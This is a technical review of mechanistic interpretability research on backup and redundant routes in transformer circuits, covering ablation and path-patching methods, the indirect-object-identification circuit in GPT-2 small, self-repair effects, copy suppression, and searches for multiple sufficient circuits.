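# Redundant and alternative routes in neural network circuits, and the joint interventions that reveal them

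## Circuits, ablations and the tests used to recover a causal graph

A circuit is a subgraph of a neural network's computation that researchers offer as the explanation of one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The search for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained network has learned. In the standard causal test, researchers disturb one part of the network, measure how the output changes, and keep the part in the circuit if the change is large. But trained networks often have backup or parallel routes. If a second route can do the same job as the first, disturbing only the first changes the output little, so the disturbed part looks irrelevant. Joint interventions, which disturb two or more parts in the same run, can reveal such routes. Most of the evidence comes from language models with up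 to about 8 billion parameters, especially GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019.

### The residual stream and the computation graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between tokens. It compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from that position and earlier ones, then copies value vectors mostly from the positions that match best. An MLP works on one position at a time. Researchers usually treat heads and MLPs as the components of a circuit, the parts they can intervene on separately.

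All of these components communicate through the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum, at each position, of the original token vector and every layer's output so far. A component reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in. Information stays in the stream until a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 9 can read what a head in layer 0 wrote even if no layer in between processes it. One route runs straight from the token vector to the output, bypassing every layer.

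Information can therefore pass around any single component. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give a small example with two blocks, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each route: through both blocks, through f₁ alone, through f₀ alone, and past both. Each additional block doubles the number of routes. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks, 12 attention and 12 MLP, so it has 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, routes, even without counting each attention head separately.

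A computation graph records the same structure more compactly. Its nodes are components, and an edge from component j to component i stands for the contribution of j to the input of i. In the notation of Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, component i computes

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

where y₀ is the token vector and each term in the bracket corresponds to one edge. A route is a chain of edges from input to output. The number of edges depends on how finely a researcher divides the network. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave each head separate query, key and value inputs and counted about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small.

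### One prompt and its corrupted twin

The best-studied circuit performs indirect object identification, or IOI. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built prompts of this kind from 15 templates and scored the network by its logit difference. A logit is a token's raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because the network also gives probability to words that aren't names, which the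 logit difference ignores. Below, "damage" means the fall in such a score after an intervention.

Tests of a circuit usually need a second, corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The sentence is still grammatical, but no name repeats and no answer is right. The choice of corrupted prompt determines what a test can detect because, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, replacing activations across two prompts finds only the components that respond to the difference between them. A component that detects English text, or signals that a name should come next, behaves the same on both prompts, so the test misses it.

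To ablate a component is to replace its output, and researchers use three main replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant.
- Mean ablation inserts the average output over a set of reference prompts. This keeps what the prompts share, such as the presence of a name, and removes what varies, such as which name it is. Wang and colleagues averaged over the three-name prompts, because an average over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the fact that one name repeats.
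- Resample ablation inserts the output that the component produced on some other prompt, so that the replacement is at least a value that occurs in practice.

Researchers can use a matched pair of prompts for two tests, noising and denoising. Noising runs the original prompt and replaces chosen components with their values from the corrupted prompt. If the score falls, the behaviour depended on the original values. Denoising runs the corrupted prompt and restores chosen components to their values from the original. If the score recovers, the restored values were enough. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. In their invented example, a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising identifies the two token vectors, the head and the neuron,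 since losing any one of them breaks the completion. Denoising one component at a time identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head leaves "Peace" corrupted, whereas the restored neuron already carries the result of everything upstream. This arrangement, in which every input has to work, is called an AND gate.

Replacing a component's output also changes everything downstream, so the component may have affected the model's output directly or through another head. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to distinguish these cases. They run the original and corrupted prompts and store the activations. They then rerun the original prompt with one sender head set to its corrupted value and all other heads frozen at their original values, and record what a chosen receiver would compute. In a final run of the original prompt, they set only the receiver to the recorded value and let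 everything after it respond. The damage in that run measures the connection from sender to receiver, including paths through MLPs but not paths through a third head.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of routes. They give each route its own copy of the input, as in the equation above, and feed the corrupted prompt to the routes that are unimportant under a given hypothesis. They tested the textbook account of how a two-layer attention-only model continues repeated text. The routes in that account explained 28.2% of the behaviour, on a scale where 0% means no better than ignoring the two heads responsible. Adding routes through first-layer heads raised the figure to 48.6%, so the textbook account had left out routes that the model was using. Many of these heads pass along token information that also travels directly down the residual stream.

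### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work back from the output and assembled a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Each head is labelled by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Where it acts | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | The word after the first "John" | Copies information about "John" onto that word |
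| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | The second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | The second "John" | Provides the same signal, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The last word | Attends to the second "John" and turns the name-movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | The last word | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
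| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | The last word | Attends to names and lowers their logits |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | The last word | Contributes little until the name-movers fail, then supplies "Mary" |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. These heads pass on both the name to avoid and the position to avoid, and Wang and colleagues separated the two by inserting outputs from altered prompts. With a random name but the right position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the right name but the position reversed, it fell to −0.99, which means "John" now had the higher logit. Position evidently has the larger effect, and a test using a corrupted prompt that left it unchanged would have missed most of what these heads do.

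The evidence for these roles is uneven. It is strong for the name-movers. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a name, all three heads placed that name among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the duplicate-token heads, they had mainly attention patterns. The backup class is more mixed than its name suggests, and they found it only when they ablated all the name-movers together.

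### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also proposed three criteria for judging a circuit C against the full model M. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when every head outside C is mean-ablated, and let C \ K be the circuit without a set of heads K.

A circuit is faithful if it alone performs about as well as the model, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. For the IOI circuit the gap was 0.46, so its 26 heads kept 87% of the score. Later work often rescales the measure. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)), where ∅ is the network with every component ablated. This equals 1 when the circuit and the model score the same.

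A faithful circuit can still omit half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, joined by an OR gate, an arrangement in which any one input is enough. C₁ alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly, yet it is only half of what the model contains. Completeness therefore requires that circuit and model stay alike after the same heads are gone from both. For every subset K of C,

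|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small. Take C₁ as the proposed circuit and let K be all of it. The circuit is now empty and fails, while the model still has C₂ and succeeds, and the large gap exposes the omission.

The IOI circuit has 2²⁶ subsets of heads, about 67 million, so the researchers tested a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search, which built K one node at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete by the researchers' own test. They also scored a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so choosing between the two by faithfulness would have meant discarding the backup heads. However, removing random sets or whole classes of heads quickly showed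 that the simpler circuit was less complete.

Minimality guards against padding. For every node v in C there should be some set K, drawn from the rest of the circuit, for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. The freedom to choose K matters here, because a head with a working substitute shows its effect only once the substitute has gone. Every node in the IOI circuit passed with at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low bar for some of them.

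### Automated search

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, but automated methods use the same interventions to decide which edges to keep. ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts from the full graph and works from the output back towards the input. It replaces each edge's value in turn with the corrupted one, and permanently deletes the edge if this increases the distance between the graph's predictions and the model's by less than a threshold τ. Edge attribution patching, introduced by Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoids a separate run for every edge. It multiplies the change in each edge's activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the score. This estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, and the method keeps the k edges with the largest estimates. The estimates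 are rough, and on one task they correlated only weakly with the results of exact replacement (R² = 0.27). A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the prompts. It did best on average in the comparison by Mueller and colleagues, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, still treat it as the state of the art. Bhaskar and colleagues instead learn a mask that gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, which sets the blend of its original and corrupted values. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together, keeping the output close to the model's while driving most of the numbers to zero.

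All these methods depend on a score to choose among graphs, and a worse graph can score higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from four search methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matched the model's answers less well on new prompts. They attribute part of the problem to ablation, which makes the retained components compute on inputs they would not normally receive.

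A search thus drops an edge from the recovered graph when replacing it, on particular prompts and with a particular set of other edges in place, changes a score too little. The MLPs in GPT-2 small show how much the result can depend on which other components are in place. Wang and colleagues ablated them one at a time and found that the network still did IOI well without any of them except the first. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first together, the network could no longer do the task. Those eleven MLPs may compensate for one another, or each may make a small contribution, with the task failing only when enough of these are lost. Single ablations cannot distinguish these cases. The same uncertainty applies to every edge that a search has dropped, so it is unclear when an absent edge is evidence of an absent route.

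## Backup components that take over after damage

In 2022 Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-mover heads in GPT-2 small at once, to check whether they had missed any similar heads. The logit difference on the IOI task fell by only 5%, even though these three heads make the largest direct contribution to the model's answer.

They then repeated the path-patching search on the damaged network and labelled the eight heads with the strongest direct influence on the logits as backup name-movers. In the intact network, four of these heads resembled name-movers, two attended equally to "Mary" and "John" and copied both names, one attended more to the first "John" and copied that, and one appeared to copy the subjects of clauses. The researchers selected the heads by their influence after the ablation, not by how much that influence had grown, so a head in this class did not necessarily contribute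 more than before. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a clear increase for head 10.6, whose direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.07 to 0.21 once the name-movers were removed, while a randomly chosen comparison head stayed near zero.

Researchers call this kind of recovery self-repair, although the weights stay the same and later components compute on a different input.

### The Hydra effect

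A year later, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported self-repair in a much larger model and on a different task. The researchers studied Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its outputs with those from 15 other prompts, then measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

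They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The model normalises the final residual stream, dividing it by a factor σ, and converts the result into logits with a linear map. If σ stays fixed, a token's logit is a sum over layers, apart from a term for the original token vector:

logit = (1/σ) · Σₗ w·(aₗ + mₗ)

Here aₗ and mₗ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer l, and w is the direction in the residual stream that raises this token's logit. Each term is a direct effect, the part of a layer's influence that reaches the output without passing through later layers. The total effect is the drop in the logit when researchers ablate the layer and let everything after it respond.

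For most prompts and layers, the damage from ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. It should be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures also correlated poorly outside the late layers. McGrath and colleagues therefore recorded every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the predicted token, while the other attention layers' contributions hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

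The late MLPs provided a second source of recovery. In the intact model, many of them lowered the logit of the token the model was about to predict. When an attention layer that promoted this token was ablated, they lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two sources together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The attention layers provided much of the recovery after ablations at earlier layers, but after an ablation at layer 23, almost all of it came from the MLPs.

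A toy model in the same paper shows why an ablation score cannot distinguish these two sources. In the intact network, x equals the input u, and the output is y = x + f. The ablation sets x to zero.

- In erasure, f = −x. The output is 0 before the ablation and 0 after it.
- In replacement, f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise. The output is u before the ablation and u after it.

In both cases x has a direct effect of u and a total effect of zero. But the second part was already cancelling x's effect in the first case, whereas in the second case it takes over when x is removed.

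### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one attention head at a time on general text. In their main experiment they ran Pythia-1B, from a family of openly released models, on a million tokens of its own training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and scored the logit of the correct next token. In terms of damage, their definition is

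repair = D − damage

where D is the direct effect that the ablated head loses. If a head loses a direct effect of 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.2, the repair is 0.3. The measure is a net one. If the ablation also makes some later components perform worse, that breakage reduces the figure, and it can turn it negative.

Most heads matter for only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged over the 2% of tokens on which a head's direct effect was largest. They found repair for many heads in the later layers, across model families and sizes. Repair was usually incomplete, leaving a small but noticeable loss, and it varied greatly between tokens. For a single head, repair could be close to zero on one token and exceed the head's whole direct effect on another, so removing the head improved the prediction. Head 20.14 of Pythia-410M had sizeable direct effects that were not clearly related to the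 damage. They concluded from this that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

One of the mechanisms they identified involves no later head or MLP. Before the logits, the LayerNorm step divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the stream shortens it, so the network divides by a smaller factor S′ and every remaining contribution grows. If nothing except LayerNorm comes after the head,

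damage = (S/S′) · D − (S/S′ − 1) · z

where z is the token's original logit. Suppose that z is 15, D is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The damage is then 0.51 − 0.30 = 0.21, so a 2% change of scale makes up for more than half of the loss. For head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, S exceeded S′ on 91% of them under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation.

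Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%, and they recommend treating the figure as rough. The figure also depends on the score, because rescaling multiplies whatever the score measures. On a logit difference of 4, the same 2% adds only 0.08. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, scored a difference between two answers and swapped activations between matched prompts instead of deleting them. They attributed at most 4.5% of the response to rescaling.

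The other mechanism refines McGrath and colleagues' finding about MLPs. Suppose one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the first also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the repair is 0.7x. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to a few neurons at a time. When they ablated a late head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer offset at least a tenth of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens examined. The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer also shift slightly, with changes that largely cancel.

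### Copy suppression

Attention heads can produce repair in the same way, as the two negative name-movers of the IOI circuit do. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers the word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

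McDougall and colleagues found this behaviour in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a word, that word is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, when the stream predicts a word, the head attends most strongly to that word. They then ablated everything the head does except suppress words that the model was predicting and that had already occurred. The head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's output probabilities.

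On an IOI prompt, the name-movers raise the logit of "Mary" and the negative heads lower it. Ablating the name-movers leaves less for the negative heads to suppress, so they subtract less and the logit difference recovers. To measure the negative heads' share of this repair, McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's direct contribution before and after the ablation. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change across all the later heads.

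Much of the rest came from backup heads. These raise the logit of the name they attend to, and attend to it less when the name-movers predict it, whereas negative heads lower the logit and attend more. Removing the name-movers therefore makes a backup head attend more to "Mary" and copy more of it. It is less clear what backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues tested the obvious candidate, the direction in the stream that stands for "Mary" in the output. When they prevented the change along this direction from reaching the later heads, most of the backup heads behaved much as before, so something else in the stream must control them.

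### Active compensation and passive redundancy

In all these cases except rescaling, a later component changes its output after the ablation, which is called active compensation. In passive redundancy, the surviving component's output stays the same, but the result now depends on it. Suppose that a late head attends to "Mary" whenever two incoming signals add up to more than 2, and that each signal has a strength of 3. If one signal disappears, the other is still enough, and the late head behaves as before. A search for components that contribute more after damage will miss this route, because no component's contribution has grown. The repair formula misses it too. D is zero because the lost signal acted only through the late head, and the damage is zero because that head behaves as before, so the repair is also zero. Rescaling is a borderline case, in which the surviving components' outputs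 stay the same but the final normalisation gives them more weight.

Researchers can distinguish active compensation from passive redundancy by ablating the first component while holding the suspected backup at the output it had in the intact network. If the backup was compensating actively, this does more damage than ablating the first component alone. If it was passively redundant, holding its output fixed makes no difference, because that output would have stayed the same anyway, and only removing both components would reveal its role.

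Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ran this test on IOI prompts in six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. They ablated retrieval heads, the counterparts of the name-movers, until these had lost a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits. They also accounted for all the repair with an exact identity:

damage = D − R − B − N

R is the reduction in suppression by copy-suppression heads, B is the change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of final normalisation. The table below splits B into heads and MLPs. The last column shows the results when Gupta and colleagues repeated the ablation while holding the main backup heads at their original outputs.

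| Pythia model | Lost contribution (D) | Released suppression (R) | Other heads | MLPs | Normalisation (N) | Damage | Damage with backup heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 1.32 |
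| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

The three smaller models recovered completely, ending slightly above their original scores, while the three larger ones recovered less than half of the loss. In the 410M model, most of the repair came from released suppression, whereas in the 1B and 1.4B models almost all of it came from other heads. With only one training run per size, some of these differences may be due to chance in training rather than size. The same paper found that released suppression also declined with size in OPT, a second model family. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, it measured 0.97 logits of repair after ablating ten retrieval heads, of which released suppression supplied 0.32 and the remaining heads and MLPs 0.51.

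The last column shows active compensation at every model size, which the net figure can understate. In the 12B model, the other heads contributed only 0.07 logits more after the ablation, yet holding the main backup heads fixed increased the damage by 0.30. In the 2.8B model, it increased the damage by 0.84, to well above the contribution originally lost. The held heads also influence later components, and some of the surviving heads changed in the opposite direction. Covering 90% of the positive response took one head in the 1B model and 34 in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that responses spread over so many heads may partly cancel, but they have not tested this.

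They also examined what activates the backup heads. They removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input to selected later heads, instead of ablating the retrieval heads everywhere. The backup heads' contributions then hardly changed or fell slightly, so these heads seem to respond to wider changes in the network rather than to the missing output itself. In GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues had found signs of a more direct link in the weights, which predicted less attention to a name when a name-mover head copies it. The two results come from different models, and it is unclear whether backup heads work the same way in both.

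### A switch or a steady response

In the toy model of replacement, f works like a switch, staying at zero until x departs from its normal value. A real component could instead respond in proportion to the remaining signal. An ordinary ablation cannot distinguish the two because it tests the network at only one level of damage.

Ahmad and colleagues therefore removed a signal by degrees. They gave four instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, pairs of statements that differed in one detail, one statement true and the other false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers set these neurons to values between those for the two statements. They expressed each setting as a dose λ, which is 1 at the original value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the value from the other statement. At every dose they measured how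 much a later unit, such as a single neuron, contributed to the verdict. Within this range the contribution followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the damaged neurons, and γ is a fixed slope. If γ is negative, the contribution rises as the signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call the unit a counterweight. Of 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at ½ and −½, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range, whereas a switch would have produced a flat stretch and then a jump. In GPT-2 small, the contributions of seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach also followed a line, all with negative slopes.

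On this evidence, Ahmad and colleagues reject the view that repair has no single explanation. They argue that an ablation releases an opposition already present in the intact network, and they call this release passive. Under the definitions used here, it is still active compensation because the counterweight's output changes. For these units, the straight line rules out a special response that begins only after damage. A unit with a negative slope does not necessarily work against the right answer in the intact network. If "own" is larger than the size of γ, the unit contributes positively at λ = 1 and contributes more as the signal fades, as a backup name-mover would.

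The claim of a single explanation goes beyond what the experiment shows. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. Their law describes how strongly each unit responds but doesn't explain why training produced that slope.

### Why repair arises

Self-repair does not require dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero and so should favor networks that tolerate lost parts. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout as the cause, but self-repair also occurs in Chinchilla 7B, which DeepMind trained without it. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models that were also trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues regarded the hypothesis as disproved, although dropout could still have strengthened the backup heads in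 GPT-2 small. They conjectured, but did not test, that gradient descent occasionally breaks components during training and that this "natural dropout" favors robustness.

Rushing and Nanda discussed a different idea, iterative inference, in which the residual stream holds a provisional guess at the output and each layer acts to reduce the remaining error. On this view, several heads may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name. The first head to do it also writes a signal that the job is done, which keeps later heads from repeating it. If a researcher ablates the first head, that signal is missing and a later head does the job.

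Some of Rushing and Nanda's experiments fit the iterative inference account. When they gave the backup heads the earlier version of the residual stream that the name-movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names. Backup heads also copy names in some ordinary text without any ablation. In GPT-2 medium, head 21.1 contributed less when they added its output back into its input, as if that output marked the task as complete. However, they saw no obvious repair of previous-token or induction heads, and a multi-stage operation such as S-inhibition would be hard to repeat in later layers. Iterative inference may therefore explain the repair of simple, repeatable operations near the output, but probably not the repair of everything upstream.

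Repair may also be a side effect of mechanisms useful in the intact network. Copy suppression is the best example. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 lowers GPT-2 small's overall prediction error by suppressing words the model would otherwise wrongly repeat. The head also reduces the model's overconfidence, whereas most other heads increase it. Why training produces copy-suppressing heads is still unsettled. McDougall and colleagues considered both that they improve calibration and that they correct naive copying by earlier layers.

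Whole layers can also oppose one another in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to partly reverse the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The opposition grew almost linearly when they amplified the previous layer's output. When they removed that output from the next layer's input, the next layer often wrote in the missing layer's direction instead, most strongly in early layers. They propose that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, but did not test this directly. GPT-2 has both backup heads and copy suppression but does not show this pattern,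 so correction between neighbouring layers cannot be the general cause of self-repair.

This opposition develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, which has public training checkpoints, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent pattern after 5% of training. By 21%, the opposition had appeared in the middle layers, and it then spread and strengthened. Gupta and colleagues followed copy suppression through the training of four Pythia models. Suppression broadly rose and fell with an overshoot, in which the middle layers favour the right name more strongly than the final output does. Suppression may develop to correct this excess, which would explain why the 410M model, with a large overshoot, has more suppression to release than the 12B model, which has none. This evidence is only correlational, and the overshoot disappears when the score compares the right name with the whole vocabulary instead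 of with the other name.

Later training can also change the amount of self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of name-mover 9.9 increased during fine-tuning on IOI prompts. The paper's hypothesis, which it says needs further investigation, is that dropout and the strengthening of the existing circuit add backup name-movers over time.

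## Several sufficient circuits inside one undamaged network

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) claim, mainly for IOI in GPT-2 small, that an undamaged network already holds several circuits for the same task, each able to do it alone. This is a stronger claim than that backup heads matter once something else has failed. They reject the common assumption, which they call the functional anisotropy hypothesis, that each of a model's abilities depends on a unique or nearly unique circuit. They distinguish their claim from the Hydra effect because they hold that the alternative circuits are active in normal operation.

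### A search that penalises reused edges

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, introduced DiscoGP, the search on which this work builds. It looks for subgraphs that still do the task when every other edge carries zero. Chen and colleagues call such a subgraph a sheaf. DiscoGP trains a mask that switches parts of the network on or off. It can mask individual weights as well as edges, but Chen and colleagues mask only edges. Each edge e has one trainable number, lₑ, and a training step goes as follows:

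1. The method adds random noise to lₑ and squeezes the result into a score sₑ between 0 and 1.
2. If sₑ is above ½, the edge stays on. Otherwise it carries zero.
3. The masked network runs on the task prompts, and a loss function scores the result.
4. Gradient descent adjusts every lₑ to reduce the loss. Switching an edge on or off has no useful gradient, so this step uses the gradient of the continuous score sₑ instead.

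Chen and colleagues use a loss with four terms:

L = fidelity + λ₁ · sparsity + λ₂ · completeness + λ₃ · overlap

- Fidelity is low when the masked network gives the full model's answer a high probability.
- Sparsity is (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over all |E| edges. Here σ(lₑ) is the probability that edge e stays on in a given step, so the term is the expected fraction of edges in use.
- Completeness scores the remainder, which is the network without the selected edges. This term is lowest when the remainder gives every candidate answer the same probability.
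- Overlap, the new term, is (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed only over edges that an earlier search selected.

An edge from the earlier subgraph therefore has a weight of λ₁ + λ₃ in the loss, while any other edge has a weight of λ₁, which discourages reuse but still allows it.

On IOI, the method found two subgraphs, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289, out of about 32,500. They share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them, an overlap of 4.1%. Each subgraph ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. On eight other benchmarks, covering grammar and Python documentation, the subgraphs in each pair overlapped by 5% to 11% and were 91% to 100% accurate.

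Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance, but A and B share about twice as many edges as the roughly 46 expected from two random subgraphs of the same sizes. The components overlap much more than the edges do. Of the components that appear in either subgraph, 64% appear in both, although chance alone would give about 54% because each subgraph uses around 70% of the network's components. A and B therefore connect many of the same components through largely different edges.

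The researchers then ran the penalised search 20 times. The subgraphs averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they covered 7,382 edges, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20. Most of this variety did not need the penalty, since 20 subgraphs found by changing only the search's random seed covered 6,560 edges and had 20 edges in common. In Pythia-160M, the penalised subgraphs covered 11,470 edges and had 39 in common, but they averaged only about 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, so they are weaker evidence of several complete circuits.

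Chen and colleagues interpret the shrinking intersection as evidence against a common core. But 20 random subgraphs of this size would have no edge in common. Chen and colleagues also found that an 11-edge intersection could do IOI by itself with more than 90% accuracy, which looks very much like a core.

### A circuit of three edges

Chen and colleagues searched those 11 edges for the smallest subset that still worked. They found a chain of three edges that runs from the token vectors to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 10.7, and then to the output. With everything else set to zero, this chain favoured the right name on 86.7% of prompts.

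Head 10.7 is an unexpected source of right answers, because it is a negative name-mover and normally lowers the logit of "Mary". The wiring suggests how it can produce the right answer alone. Nothing reaches the head's query and key inputs, so its attention cannot depend on the words and spreads evenly over the prompt. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so if the head lowers each word's logit in proportion to the attention on it, it lowers "John" more and leaves "Mary" with the higher logit. This explanation is inferred from the wiring and is not an experimental result. If it is right, the chain reaches the answer by a method that the intact network does not use.

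The chain's role in the full network is hard to interpret. When Chen and colleagues removed any one of the three edges from the full network, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher. When they removed any two, it fell to about 31%, so the network preferred the wrong name on most prompts. They conclude that no single edge is indispensable. But the three edges form one chain, so removing any one already breaks it, and removing a second should matter only through other routes that use the same edges. For instance, once the edge between head 10.7 and the output is removed, the head can influence the answer only through the few components after it, so it is unclear why also changing what the head reads should reduce accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%.

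On the full IOI task, the three edges were difficult to replace. Removing them from the earlier subgraphs reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, and searches that excluded them found no subgraph with more than 80% accuracy. The searches succeeded again when Chen and colleagues split the prompts by name order. In each group, however, the answer is always the first name or always the second, so a subgraph could succeed by position alone, without detecting which name occurs twice. These results therefore do not show that IOI has another solution.

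### Removing one circuit from the full network

If A and B were independent circuits for IOI, the network should still perform the task after either one is removed. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, along with about 30,000 others, but the remaining network's accuracy was only 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing. With B removed instead, accuracy was 45.8%.

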